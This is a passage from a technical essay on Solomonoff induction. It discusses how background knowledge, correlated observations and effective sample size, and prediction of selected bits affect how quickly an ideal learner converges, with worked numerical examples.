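Some bad priors also come close to passing the test. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine behind a dogmatic prior can run ordinary programs with −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, where ε is the expected reward below which the agent abandons its policy. For ε = 0.01, that is 7 bits. A translator in the other direction must describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it can be short if the policy is simple. A machine that locks an agent into doing nothing may therefore count as natural.

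Short translators between machines limit the bias. If Kolmogorov was right that these translators are hundreds of bits long, a learner whose data supply thousands of bits of likelihood ratio can ignore the choice of machine. But offsetting a 300-bit bias takes 30,000 observations if each supplies 0.01 bit, and in the three-program example seven bits were enough to reverse a prediction. When evidence is this limited, the theorems can't justify preferring one natural machine to another. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a particular machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias, or set of assumptions about which patterns to expect.

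### Supplying background knowledge first

When data are limited, the most useful defence against the influence of the choice of machine is that real learners seldom start from nothing. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to give Solomonoff induction background knowledge y. The first places y before the new data, as if the predictor had already observed it. The second measures each hypothesis ν by its conditional complexity K(ν|y), the length of the shortest program that produces ν when the machine also receives y as input. They consider the two nearly equivalent in theory.

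Conditional complexity is never larger than ordinary complexity, apart from a constant, because a program can ignore y. When y contains most of what a hypothesis needs, it is far smaller. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a stream that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. Before any data, the bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors. After one copy of the image, a short program can describe the rest of the stream by repeating what has already appeared. In general, after n observations x, the expected error still to come is at most

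(K(μ|x) + K(n)) × ln 2,

plus a constant, where the error is the sum of the Hellinger distances between the predictions and the true probabilities.

Background knowledge also reduces the dependence on the machine. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that if y is all of science, then y followed by the new data is a long string however few the new data are, so the choice of machine should make little difference. One reason is that y may already contain the translators. A program on machine 1 can then use the description of machine 2 in y, and needs extra instructions only to locate that description.

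In the two-machine example, though, even a trillion-bit library would leave the disagreement unchanged if it contained no evidence favoring A or B and nothing that made either easier to describe.

Background knowledge y can also make early predictions worse. Rathmanner and Hutter expect conditional complexity never to slow convergence, because the true hypothesis gets at least as much weight as before. The error bound therefore gets no worse, but early predictions still can, because false hypotheses may gain weight too. Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits with or without y, while y shortens a false rival from 500 bits to 10. The odds go from 2^400 to 1 in favour of the truth to 2^90 to 1 against it. The bound is unchanged, but the learner now needs more than 90 bits of evidence to favour the true theory.

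When y is relevant and accurate, it supplies most of the information the learner needs. Suppose a theory takes 10,000 bits to describe from nothing and 100 bits given y. The limit on the total squared error then falls from about 3,466 to about 35. The learner may need only a few informative observations, because y has supplied the other 9,900 bits. Whether general relativity is simpler than Newton's theory may even depend on how much of the mathematics y already contains.

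Someone had to acquire that knowledge, usually from a great many earlier observations. Rathmanner and Hutter note that an agent using Solomonoff induction from "birth" would have all of it in its own history. A reasoner that has only ever made a handful of observations has no such y, so its bound depends on the full K(μ) relative to its chosen machine.

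## How much evidence correlated observations carry

In the two-machine example, how soon a learner came to favour the true theory depended on how much evidence each observation supplied, not on its size. One frame from the robot's webcam contains about 66 million bits, but it may supply less evidence on a given question than a single coin toss, especially if it is almost identical to the previous frame.

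### Three ways to count bits

The amount of information in a recording can mean any of three quantities. The number of bits received is the size of the file. The number of bits left after compression is the length of the shortest description that reproduces the file exactly. The number of bits that bear on a question is how much the file reduces our uncertainty about the answer.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) compares two measures of compressed size. Claude Shannon's entropy is the average number of bits needed to transmit a message from a source whose probabilities are known. Kolmogorov complexity measures a single message, regardless of its source. The two can differ enormously. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is a huge file with no short description. But the average complexity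 of a source's messages matches its entropy, up to the length of a description of the source.

Mutual information, Shannon's measure of relevance, is the entropy of the answer before we see the data minus its average entropy afterwards. It can't exceed the entropy of the data.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times to estimate its bias. If the coin is nearly fair, the record takes up about 1,000 bits and hardly compresses. But the number of heads contains all of the record's information about the bias, and it takes less than 10 bits to write down. Nearly all of the 1,000 bits describe the order of the heads and tails, which is irrelevant to the bias. Statisticians call a summary like the number of heads a sufficient statistic. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a version of this idea for individual strings, which separates the meaningful information in a string from the noise.

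They also prove that processing data never increases its mutual information with anything else. A better analysis can recover relevant bits that a worse one missed, but it can't create any.

### Two cameras with the lens cap on

titotal illustrates the gap between data and knowledge with two cameras in a pitch-black room, both with their lens caps on. One takes 400-megapixel pictures. The other is a Game Boy Camera, a Nintendo accessory from 1998 that takes pictures of 128 by 112 pixels in four shades of grey. At 24 bits per pixel, the large picture contains 9.6 billion bits, about 335,000 times as many as the small one, but titotal points out that it gives hardly any more information.

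If both pictures were completely black, compression would expose this, since "all black" is a very short description. But real sensors produce noise even in the dark. Heat sets electrons moving in the sensor, and measuring their charge and converting it to digits both introduce errors. LavaRnd, a project that generates random numbers for cryptography, uses this noise from a webcam with its lens cap on and its gain turned up. Hackaday's *random number generator uses camera noise* (2026) describes a homemade device that works the same way.

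Suppose each pixel of the large picture contains one bit of unpredictable noise, while the small camera's four shades are too coarse to record any noise.

| | Game Boy Camera | 400-megapixel camera |
|---|---|---|
| Bits received | 28,672 | 9.6 billion |
| Bits left after compression | a few | 400 million |
| Bits about the contents of the room | 0 | 0 |

The 400 million bits of noise are as incompressible as data can be, and no amount of intelligence could extract a picture of the room from them. They also don't change a Bayesian's odds between two theories about the room, because both theories give each bit a probability of 1/2, making the likelihood ratio 1.

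Hackaday notes that the speckles show up more at higher temperatures, so the same noise can be used to estimate how warm the sensor is. For that purpose, the large picture's 400 million pixels are 400 million measurements, and the picture is far more informative than one from the Game Boy Camera.

### Effective sample size

The frames of a video contain relevant information, but much of it is the same from one frame to the next. Statisticians measure this repetition by the effective sample size. The *Effective sample size* page in the documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, defines it as the number of independent samples with the same estimation power as the correlated ones. The typical error of an estimate is proportional to 1/√(effective sample size). Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, warns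 that the standard formula for the uncertainty of an average does not work when observations are correlated.

Suppose we want to know the average brightness of a flickering scene. In the simplest model, each frame's deviation from the average is ρ times the previous frame's deviation plus a new random disturbance. This is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring frames. Frames k steps apart have correlation ρ^k. If ρ = 0.99, the correlation takes 69 frames to fall to one half.

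To find out what a new frame adds, subtract the part that the previous frame already predicted, which leaves

new frame − ρ × previous frame.

If the average brightness is m and a single frame has variance σ², this difference has mean (1−ρ)m and variance (1−ρ²)σ². It still depends on m, but only weakly when ρ is close to 1. As a measurement of m, it is worth (1−ρ)²/(1−ρ²) of an independent frame, which simplifies to (1−ρ)/(1+ρ). For a long series of n frames, therefore,

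effective sample size ≈ n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ).

At ρ = 0.99, each new frame carries 1/199 as much evidence as an independent one, so 2,000 frames are equivalent to about 10 independent frames. A more exact figure is 11, because the first frame has no predecessor and counts in full. Treating the frames as independent would understate the error in the average by a factor of about 14.

A faster camera doesn't help. If it takes twice as many frames in the same time, the correlation between neighbours rises to √0.99, or about 0.995, and the 4,000 frames still count as about 10 independent ones. The effective sample size depends on how long the recording lasts compared with how long the flicker takes to die away. Negative correlation helps the learner. If ρ is −0.5, a high value tends to follow a low one, so their errors partly cancel and each observation counts as three independent ones.

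Even moderate correlations greatly reduce how much evidence a series carries. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025) calculate in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* that a series of 4,096 values counts as about 2,731 independent ones when the correlation ρ is 0.2, and only 455 when ρ is 0.8.

### Errors that every observation shares

In an AR(1) process, the correlation between observations fades as they get further apart, so a long enough recording can make the error as small as we like. But more data doesn't remove an error that all the observations share. If a camera's clock runs 1% fast, it overstates every time interval by 1%. The acceleration of a falling object is 2 × distance / time², so every estimate of the acceleration comes out about 2% too low, no matter how many videos we record with that camera.

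When every pair of observations has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1−ρ)/n).

More data shrink the second term but leave the first untouched. Dividing σ² by this variance gives

effective sample size = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ),

which never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ = 0.1, then 10 observations count as 5.3, 100 count as 9.2, and a million count as just under 10. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview many people in one village, whose answers tend to be alike.

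A weak correlation shared by all frames can reduce the evidence more than a strong correlation between neighbouring frames. With ρ = 0.99 between neighbours, 200,000 frames carry about as much evidence as 1,000 independent frames, and the evidence keeps growing as frames are added. But if the correlation between every pair of frames is only 0.1, no number of frames can carry more evidence than 10 independent ones. To get past this limit, the learner needs a different source of evidence, such as a second camera with its own clock.

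### Diminishing returns without repetition

titotal asks what frame 21 adds to the first 20 frames, and what frame 2,001 adds to the first 2,000. Part of the answer has nothing to do with correlation, because later observations add less even when all of them are independent.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2008), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, measure learning by predictive information, the mutual information between the past of a data stream and its future. If the stream comes from a model with d adjustable parameters, the predictive information after n observations is about

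(d/2) × log₂ n bits.

A set of n observations typically narrows each parameter to a range proportional to 1/√n. The combined range for all d parameters then shrinks in proportion to n^(−d/2), and the logarithm of that shrinkage is the amount learned. Measured in nats (natural-logarithm units of about 1.44 bits each), the total is (d/2) × ln n, which is also the extra log loss of a standard Bayesian model in the discussion of the convergence theorem. Observation n adds about d/(2n) nats, the slope of this total.

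With one parameter, frame 20 therefore adds 0.025 nats and frame 2,000 adds 0.00025, a hundredth as much. Together, though, frames 21 to 2,000 still add about 3.3 bits per parameter, compared with about 2.2 bits from the first 20, if we ignore a constant that depends on the prior.

The following table shows how correlation changes these figures when the unknown parameter is the average brightness. It compares independent frames with AR(1) frames.

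| | Independent frames | Frames with ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size after 20 frames | 20 | 1.1 |
| Learned from frame 20 | 0.025 nats | 0.0023 nats |
| Effective sample size after 2,000 frames | 2,000 | 11 |
| Learned from frame 2,000 | 0.00025 nats | 0.00023 nats |

Correlation makes frame 20 about eleven times less informative but hardly affects frame 2,000. By then, one more frame increases the effective sample size by about one part in 2,000, whether or not the frames are correlated. The learner with correlated frames is still far behind because it learned so little from the early ones, but the gap has stopped growing, at about 3.8 bits.

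Bialek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for correlated data in general. They still expect (d/2) × log₂ n bits if no long-range correlations remain once the parameters are known. An exact copy of an earlier frame, however, adds nothing, wherever it appears in the sequence.

They also show how little the size of compressed data reveals about what there is to learn. They simulated three chains of a billion "spins", each pointing up or down, so that each chain was effectively a string of bits. In all three, the entropy of a block of N spins grew in proportion to N, and on that measure the chains looked alike. Subtracting the proportional part revealed the difference:

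- In the first chain, neighbouring spins always influenced each other with the same strength. Only the last spin helped to predict the next one, and the remainder stayed constant.
- In the second, the strength changed to a new random value every 400,000 spins. An observer could estimate the current value from the data, and the remainder grew logarithmically.
- In the third, spins also influenced distant spins, with many different strengths to estimate. The remainder grew as a power of N, much faster than a logarithm.

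This remainder is the predictive information. It always grows more slowly than the amount of data, so its share of the total approaches zero. Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns.

Returns do not always diminish as d/(2n), a formula that assumes a fixed number of parameters. In a rich enough environment, like that of the third chain, more data keep letting the learner estimate new parameters, and frame 2,000 can be considerably more informative than the formula implies. In a perfectly periodic environment, further frames add no information once the learner has found the cycle and its place in it.

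### What correlated data show clearly

The 2,000 frames that counted as 10 gave a poor estimate of the average brightness. The same frames give an excellent estimate of ρ. For a long AR(1) series, the variance of the estimated correlation is about

(1−ρ²)/n.

With ρ = 0.99 and n = 2,000, the typical error in the estimate of ρ is 0.003. If the frames were independent (ρ = 0), it would be 0.022, seven times as large. Correlation reduces the error because the disturbances accumulate into large, slow swings in brightness. The further the brightness has moved from its average, the more clearly the next frame shows what fraction of the deviation remains.

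The advantage becomes even greater when the process never settles down. *Asymptotic Inference for AR(1) Penal Data* (2016) analyses groups of independent series and reports that the typical error in the estimated ρ falls as 1/√T with the length T of the series when ρ is between −1 and 1. At ρ = 1, where a series has no fixed average to estimate, the error falls faster, as 1/T, and when ρ is above 1 it falls exponentially.

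Correlation between frames also helps in a video of a falling apple. Each frame closely resembles the last, and the small differences between them show how the apple accelerates. Two thousand photographs of different apples, each taken at a random moment, would be much less repetitive but would not show any motion.

But even a precise estimate of ρ can leave us with an imprecise estimate of how long the flicker lasts, which depends on 1−ρ. The true value of 1−ρ is 0.01 and the typical error is 0.003, or about 30%, which is the relative precision we would expect from 10 independent observations. The same recording therefore counts as far more than 2,000 independent frames for estimating ρ, but only about 10 for estimating how long the flicker lasts.

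### When dependence slows learning

Learning theorists have traditionally handled dependent data by using only a small part of it in their analysis. They divide the series into blocks long enough for observations in different blocks to be nearly independent, keep one observation per block, and apply the theory of independent data to those. In an example from Gahtan and Bronstein, this reduces about 18,000 training examples with ρ = 0.8 to 230. Block length depends on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before a process's state no longer depends on where it started.

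In *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020) worked out when this loss is unavoidable. They studied learners that fit a linear rule with d coefficients to T observations, where the inputs come from a process with mixing time τ and the errors have variance σ². With independent data, the best achievable extra error is about dσ²/T. With dependent data, whether the loss can be avoided depends on where the errors come from.

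If every observation has its own independent random error, a learner can still reduce its extra error to about dσ²/T, because each input comes with a fresh measurement even though the inputs may hardly change from one step to the next. If the errors arise partly because the true relationship isn't linear, the limit rises to about τdσ²/T, and keeping only about one observation in every τ is as good as any method, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 coefficients (d), a variance (σ²) of 1, a million observations (T) and a mixing time (τ) of 1,000, the limit on the extra error rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, ignoring constants.

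The proof uses two processes that behave identically except in a region they seldom visit. The best linear rule is different for each, but with high probability both produce the same data up to time T, in which case no analysis of the data could reveal which process generated them. *Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes* (2026) uses the same idea to show that methods for learning how one random process turns into another also need more data when mixing is slow.

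Even with independent errors, slow mixing delays learning at the start. Bresler and colleagues prove that a learner needs a number of observations proportional to τ before its initial mistakes fade, because it has to wait for the process to visit all the relevant inputs. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the rule slightly after each observation, can also perform worse than a better-chosen algorithm by a factor of τ.

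*Learning with little mixing* (Ziemann and Tu, 2022) extends these favorable results to a broad range of nonlinear rules. It assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers and that past data don't help predict the next random error. Under these assumptions, after an initial period that depends on the mixing time, the learner's error shrinks as if all the observations were independent.

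Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, drop the assumption that the true rule is available. They point out that dividing the sample size by the block length k amounts to assuming the worst case, in which each data point appears k times in a row. For squared error and many common kinds of model, they replace this penalty with the actual variance of the summed errors. If the errors at successive steps are unrelated, the penalty disappears after an initial period. If they persist, it can be as large as before, which agrees with the limit Bresler and colleagues found. How much a learner can get from the data therefore depends more on whether the errors persist than on how similar the inputs look.

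Many interesting processes never mix. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, give human dialogue and a walking gait as examples. They study data that come as many separate sequences, which is closer to how developers train language models. Suppose there are 1,000 sequences of 500 steps, with a mixing time of 100. Treating each sequence as one observation gives an effective sample size of 1,000, and dividing the total number of steps by the mixing time gives 5,000. Shekhtman and colleagues show that, under fairly broad conditions, the effective sample size is the full 500,000.

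Their argument relies on Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. This information adds up over the steps of a sequence, so longer sequences help as long as each step reveals more about the parameter. Longer sequences don't help with anything settled once per sequence. For example, if each of the 1,000 sequences began with a random choice between two speakers, only those 1,000 choices would provide evidence about how often each speaker appears, no matter how long they talked.

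Dependence may also do little harm to methods that compare a new case with the most similar past ones. In *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling*, Gao, Hou and Lin (2026) study the distance from a point to its nearest neighbours and find that these neighbourhoods remain informative under dependent sampling, both in theory and on real time series.

### Choosing the right effective sample size

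A dataset has no single effective sample size, because the size depends on the question the data are used to answer. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) uses several in one analysis, including one for simple averages that varies with the size of the error being considered.

In *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025), learning from AR(1) data was slower when the correlation ρ between successive observations was higher. The learning curves coincided when plotted against n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ) instead of the number of observations, n, so correlation delayed improvement without changing the curves' overall shape.

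Gahtan and Bronstein trained networks to predict the next value of AR(1) series that differed in length but had the same effective sample size of 2,000. The gap between test error and training error averaged 0.074 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.018 for ρ = 0.8, so the networks seemed to learn more from the more strongly correlated data. Gahtan and Bronstein suggest that the networks exploit regularities in time.

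The difference in the amount of raw data is a simpler explanation for much of this result. To reach the same effective sample size, the series with ρ = 0.8 needed about 18,000 values and the one with ρ = 0.2 only 3,000. Gahtan and Bronstein matched the series with a formula that applies to estimating an average, while the networks had to learn how each value depends on the previous one. For the simplest predictor of an AR(1) series, the extra error from having to estimate ρ is about the variance of the disturbances divided by the number of values, n, whatever ρ is. Six times as much raw data should then make the error about six times smaller, and the observed gap was four times smaller. The difference is also only about 2.2 standard errors, based on the spread they give across 12 runs per condition, although they report high statistical significance.

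### How Bayes' rule treats repeats

An ideal Bayesian computes the likelihood ratio of each new observation conditional on the earlier ones, so it doesn't need a formula for effective sample size. If two theories both predict that the next frame will be a copy of the last, a copy leaves their odds unchanged.

Multiplying likelihood ratios as if correlated observations were independent overstates the evidence. Suppose a single frame gives 0.01 bit of evidence on average for one value of the average brightness over another. Treating 2,000 frames as independent gives 20 bits, which multiplies the odds by about a million. If the correlation ρ between consecutive frames is 0.99, the correct total is about 0.1 bit, which multiplies the odds by about 1.07.

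Solomonoff induction avoids this error even if no one specifies the correlation. Programs that copy most of each frame from the previous one soon gain weight, as with the stream that repeats one image. Further repeats then barely affect the predictor's other beliefs.

The error therefore lies in how people reason about the ideal, when they equate the amount of data with the amount of knowledge. The robot's webcam delivers 4,000 bits in a microsecond, but that number is only an upper limit on how much the video can reveal, on average, about any question. The camera would deliver just as many bits if it were pointed at a blank wall. So even if the laws of physics could be written in 4,000 bits, a microsecond of video would not necessarily be enough to identify them.

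## Predictable patterns inside unpredictable data

A webcam pointed at a street records leaves, faces and sensor noise along with a few things that follow simple rules. Someone who wants to learn one of those rules may not care how well a predictor does on everything else. But the bound on total error depends on K(μ), the complexity of the whole source.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, use films to illustrate the problem. A predictor receives a film as an mp4 file, guesses whether it is in colour or black and white, and sees the correct label before the next film. The rule should be fairly easy to learn. But μ has to generate the films as well as the labels, and a realistic distribution of films would be very complex, if such a distribution even makes sense.

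Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and the distribution of films takes 10 billion. The rule alone would give a bound of about 347 on the total squared error, but the bound for the whole source is about 3.5 billion. The predictor could give even odds on nearly 14 billion labels without exceeding that bound. Most of the error would probably come from predicting the films, but the theorem doesn't specify how the error is divided between films and labels.

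In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter notes that irrelevant noise does no harm if it comes from a computable distribution. A fair coin takes only a few bits to describe, so mixing a billion coin tosses into the data hardly changes K(μ). The difficulty arises when the source of the input has no short description, or none at all. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the example of images of written characters, each followed by the code for the right character. The rule linking image to code seems fairly simple, but we have no reason to assume that a simple process, or even a computable one, produced the sequence of images.

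### Repeated bits

Hutter reduced the question to a stream in which every second bit copies the one before:

00 11 00 00 11 …

The first bit of each pair can be anything, and there may be no program that generates these bits. Hutter said that any child would soon notice that the second bit copies the first, but in 2009 nobody knew whether Solomonoff induction would learn to predict the second bit.

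The convergence theorem does not settle this. One short hypothesis treats the first bit of each pair as a fair coin toss and the second as a copy. M's total log loss can exceed this hypothesis's by only a few bits. If the first bits are coin tosses, M can't beat the hypothesis on them on average, so it must predict nearly all the copies well. But if the first bits are partly predictable, M may do better on them than the hypothesis does. Suppose that after a million pairs, the hypothesis's loss on the first bits is a million bits and M's is 400,000. M could then give each copy a probability of only 66%, losing another 600,000 bits, and stay within the limit.

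Lattimore and colleagues proved that M's error on the copies nevertheless tends to zero. Their result covers any pattern that lets a program predict some of the bits, as long as the program always halts and every prediction it makes is correct.

1. Take any program whose output breaks the copying rule at some point. Run it and stop at the first break. The result is a program that prints exactly that string and halts, and it needs no extra instructions about where to stop.
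2. Let y be the stream so far, including the next correct copy. Changing the last bit of y alters its complexity by at most a constant. By step 1, all the programs that match the stream and then get this copy wrong therefore have a total weight of at most about 2^(−K(y)).
3. The programs that get it right have total weight M(y). This is larger than 2^(−K(y)), because it includes programs that print y and then carry on. An unpublished result from 2010 by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky shows that 2^(−K(y))/M(y) tends to zero along every infinite stream.

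The theorem requires M to be rescaled. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a stream of repeated bits on which the original M's probability for the correct copy does not converge to 1, because M keeps assigning some probability to the stream ending. Even on that stream, the probability of the correct copy stays above some fixed positive level.

### How large the total error can be

The 2011 proof gives no rate of convergence. Lattimore and colleagues suggested that the errors on the predictable bits might add up to no more than a constant times the complexity of the program that predicts them. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed in October 2026 that this is false. Even for the repeated-bit pattern, no finite limit on the summed error holds for all streams. For infinitely many lengths N, there are streams whose total error over the first N bits is at least proportional to

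log N / (log log N)².

This grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, it is about 1.2 after a billion bits and reaches 10 only after about 2^1000 bits. The errors on any one stream still tend to zero.

The sum of the squared errors is finite. If a k-bit program can check whether a string fits the pattern, this sum is at most proportional to

k⁴ × 2^(2k).

A finite sum of squared errors also implies that the errors tend to zero. This proves convergence without relying on the unpublished result, of which Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version.

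For k = 20, the expression is about 1.8 × 10^17, leaving out the constant. A predictor could stay within that limit while giving even odds on each of 7 × 10^17 copied bits. The robot's webcam, at four billion bits a second, would need about 11 years to deliver that many pairs. The actual errors may be far smaller, since this is only an upper limit and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial limit also holds.

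### A game of weights and flows

Both results come from a game devised by Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*. Two players, whom Bauwens and Kuznetsov call Alice and Bob, play on the tree of all finite strings, in which each string x branches into x0 and x1. Alice places weights on strings, up to a total of 1. Bob sends one unit of flow down from the root, dividing it at each branch or holding some back. Both can add more later but can't take anything back. A path's score is the sum, over the strings along it, of Alice's weight divided by Bob's flow. Alice tries to push some path's score above a target, and Bob tries to stop her.

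Alice's weight on x represents the probability that M gives to the stream reaching x and then breaking the pattern. Bob's flow through x is the probability that another predictor gives to x. The ratio of the two is an error at that step. A winning strategy for Bob gives an upper limit on M's errors, and one for Alice produces streams on which the errors accumulate.

If Alice had to place all her weights at the start, Bob could divide his flow in proportion to the weight beyond each branch, and no path would exceed 1. Her advantage comes from holding weight in reserve. Andreev and Kumok show how she can beat a target of 1 by first putting 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00:

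- If Bob sends less than 1/2 to 0, both ratios exceed 1/2 and their sum exceeds 1.
- If he sends more than 1/2 to 0, he has less than 1/2 left for the string 1. Alice puts her remaining 1/2 there, for a ratio above 1.
- If he sends exactly 1/2 to 0, he must pass all of it on to 00 to keep that path from exceeding 1. Alice then puts her 1/2 on 01. Bob can send at most 1/2 there, so the ratio is at least 1, and the weight on 0 adds at least another 1/4.

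Alice can beat any target by nesting such threats in a deep enough tree. The players add their amounts gradually because a program can approximate M only from below and cannot compute how much more weight is to come. Andreev and Kumok prove that the sums would stay bounded if Bob's side could consult an oracle for the halting problem, which would reveal the final weights.

Bob wins when the ratios are squared. Whenever some path contains C strings whose ratios all exceed 1/C, he sends just enough extra flow along it to lower one of them to 1/C. If he sends an amount δ, the amount by which Alice's weight exceeds 1/C of the flow falls by δ/C at each of the C strings, or δ in total. She has only one unit of weight, so he never needs more than one unit of flow. With C = 10, this leaves fewer than 10 ratios above 0.1 on any path, and with C = 1,000, fewer than 1,000 above 0.001. To enforce these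 limits for every C at once, Bob has to divide his flow among them, which loosens each limit somewhat.

Roughly C errors of size 1/C add up to about 1. Since this can happen at every scale, the sum of all the errors may be infinite. The squares of those C errors add up to only about 1/C, which shrinks fast enough for the sum of all the squared errors to be finite.

Replacing Bob's predictor with M introduces the exponential factor. M gives each string at least 2^(−K) times the probability that Bob gives it, where K is the complexity of Bob's strategy, including a description of the pattern. M's error at a step may therefore be up to 2^K times Bob's ratio. This factor applies to the error bound at every step, and squaring the bound doubles the exponent to 2K. In the proof of the convergence theorem, taking logarithms instead turns the same factor into a single additive term of K bits for the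 whole stream.

### Rules that label each input

Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain a much smaller limit for classification, where each input is followed by a one-bit label. Suppose a k-bit program computes the labels within some computable time limit fixed in advance. The squared errors on the labels then add up to at most a constant times

k³ × (log k)⁴,

whatever the inputs are. For k = 20 this is about 2.8 million, again leaving out the constant, which depends on the time limit.

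The improvement comes from letting Bob play against all rules of up to about k bits at once. His strategy then depends on the rough size of k instead of the particular rule, so its description is very short, and the exponential factor shrinks to a power of log k. Bob can list the rules because the time limit lets him cut off any program that runs too long.

Playing against 2^k rules could reintroduce the exponential, so Bauwens and Kuznetsov borrow an idea from the halving algorithm, a standard method in learning theory. In that algorithm, a learner with 2^k candidate rules predicts each label by majority vote. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining rules, so it makes at most k mistakes. Bauwens and Kuznetsov similarly use majorities to sort the rules' predictions into k groups. This works because all classification rules make predictions at the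 same places, immediately after each input, which patterns in general need not do.

Without squaring, the total error can still grow without limit, even for a rule that labels every input 0.

### Online algorithmic probability

M assigns probabilities to the films as well as the labels. In *On-line probability, complexity and randomness*, Chernov, Shen and colleagues defined a version of algorithmic probability that avoids this. In one of their examples, a referee tosses a coin before each game of a tournament. If the coin is fair, each outcome has probability 1/2 whatever that morning's newspaper contained, but nobody has a probability distribution over newspapers. Their online probability treats the newspapers as inputs and gives probabilities only to the tosses. The probability of the record so far stays the same when an input arrives, and is divided only when a toss follows, between the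 toss's two possible outcomes, 0 and 1.

For films, this restores the earlier limit for deterministic streams, because the films no longer reduce the weight of a program that labels them correctly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that if such a program is k bits long, the unsquared errors on the labels add up to at most k × ln 2 plus a constant. This holds however complex the films are, and the rule needs no time limit.

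The table compares the three limits for k = 20, ignoring constants. The last column shows how many predictions at even odds each limit allows.

| Method and pattern | What the limit applies to | Limit | Predictions at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, any computable pattern | Squared errors | 1.8 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 |
| M, classification with a time limit | Squared errors | 2.8 million | 11 million |
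| Online probability, any computable classification rule | Errors | 14 | 28 |

A raw recording doesn't label which bits are inputs and which are to be predicted, so someone has to mark them before using the online version. Theories of agents often include this division. Leike, for example, describes an environment as something that takes the agent's actions as inputs and assigns probabilities only to what the agent then observes.

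In *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits*, Bauwens (2013) proves that for some streams, the shortest program for predicting either the odd bits or the even bits from the bits before them is almost as long as the shortest program for the whole stream. Bauwens compares this to two actors learning a dialogue. Each produces only their own lines after hearing the other's, yet their combined effort can be almost twice that of learning the script once. If we swap the two bits in every pair, one half becomes trivial to predict and the other becomes as complex as the whole stream.

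### Picking out a simple law

Suppose a simple physical law governs a small part of a complicated recording. If the rest is noise from a simple source, the ordinary bound is small. If someone has separated the conditions of each experiment from its outcome, the online bound depends only on the length of the program that turns conditions into predicted outcomes. A predictor that receives the raw recording will eventually predict the bits that the law determines, but the known error bounds are too large to guarantee this within any realistic amount of data. Learning may be faster than these bounds guarantee, since the largest total error anyone has proved possible grows more slowly than log N.

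Most measurements also contain errors, so a law usually gives probabilities for the next bit instead of determining it. The results about M's predictions of selected bits apply only to patterns that are never broken. Lattimore and colleagues left the question open for probabilistic patterns in 2011, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorems do not cover them. Such patterns are easier to handle with online probability, because the proof of the convergence theorem works for the outcomes alone when the inputs are given, with the complexity of the law in place of K(μ).

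## When the data cannot tell theories apart

A simple law may be easy to pick out of a complicated recording and still have a rival that fits the recording equally well. If two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, no amount of data will change the odds between them. If a learner using Solomonoff induction starts out favouring one hypothesis by 1,024 to 1 because its program is ten bits shorter, the learner will still favour it by the same odds after a trillion observations.

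### Accurate predictions and future error

The odds matter for prediction because they limit the errors still to come. Let w be the share of the total weight that the true hypothesis μ holds after the data so far. As Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, point out, the expected log loss of a Bayesian mixture from then on exceeds μ's by at most

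ln(1/w) nats, or log₂(1/w) bits.

The proof is the same as for the convergence theorem, with w in place of 2^(−K(μ)). If w is 1/2, the learner can expect to lose at most 1 more bit, and if w is 1/1,024, at most 10 more bits.

Each observation changes w in a simple way:

new w = old w × (μ's probability for the observation / the mixture's probability for it)

When the mixture gives an observation a probability of 99% and that observation occurs, w can rise by only about 1%. So a long run of accurate predictions barely changes w or the bound on future error. For a deterministic source, the loss so far and the bound on the remaining loss add up to K(μ) bits. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe and the learner has lost only 30 bits over a billion predictions, it may still lose up to 970 more. In the earlier three-program example, the bound fell only from 7.3 bits to 7.0 over the eight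 ones, and the learner then lost all 7.0 bits on the ninth observation.

This is an upper limit, and the remaining loss may be zero. If the surviving rivals make the same predictions as μ for all the data still to come, the learner will never make another error, however small w is. But the learner cannot tell from its past success whether the rivals will keep agreeing with μ.

A truth that is easy to describe can also have a small w. Chernov and colleagues consider a stream of l 0s followed by 1s forever. Once the l 0s have arrived, a very short program can use them to describe the source: "as many 0s as there have been, then 1s". Yet M's loss on the first 1 is still about K(l) bits, or 29 for a typical l near a million. They find it strange that the conditional complexity of μ does not determine its posterior weight. The example shows why the earlier bound for a learner with background data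 needed the extra term K(n).

### Narrow and wide swings of a pendulum

Rival theories in science seldom agree exactly. More often they differ by an amount that is tiny in familiar conditions and large elsewhere. A pendulum is a good example. The textbook formula for the time of one full swing is

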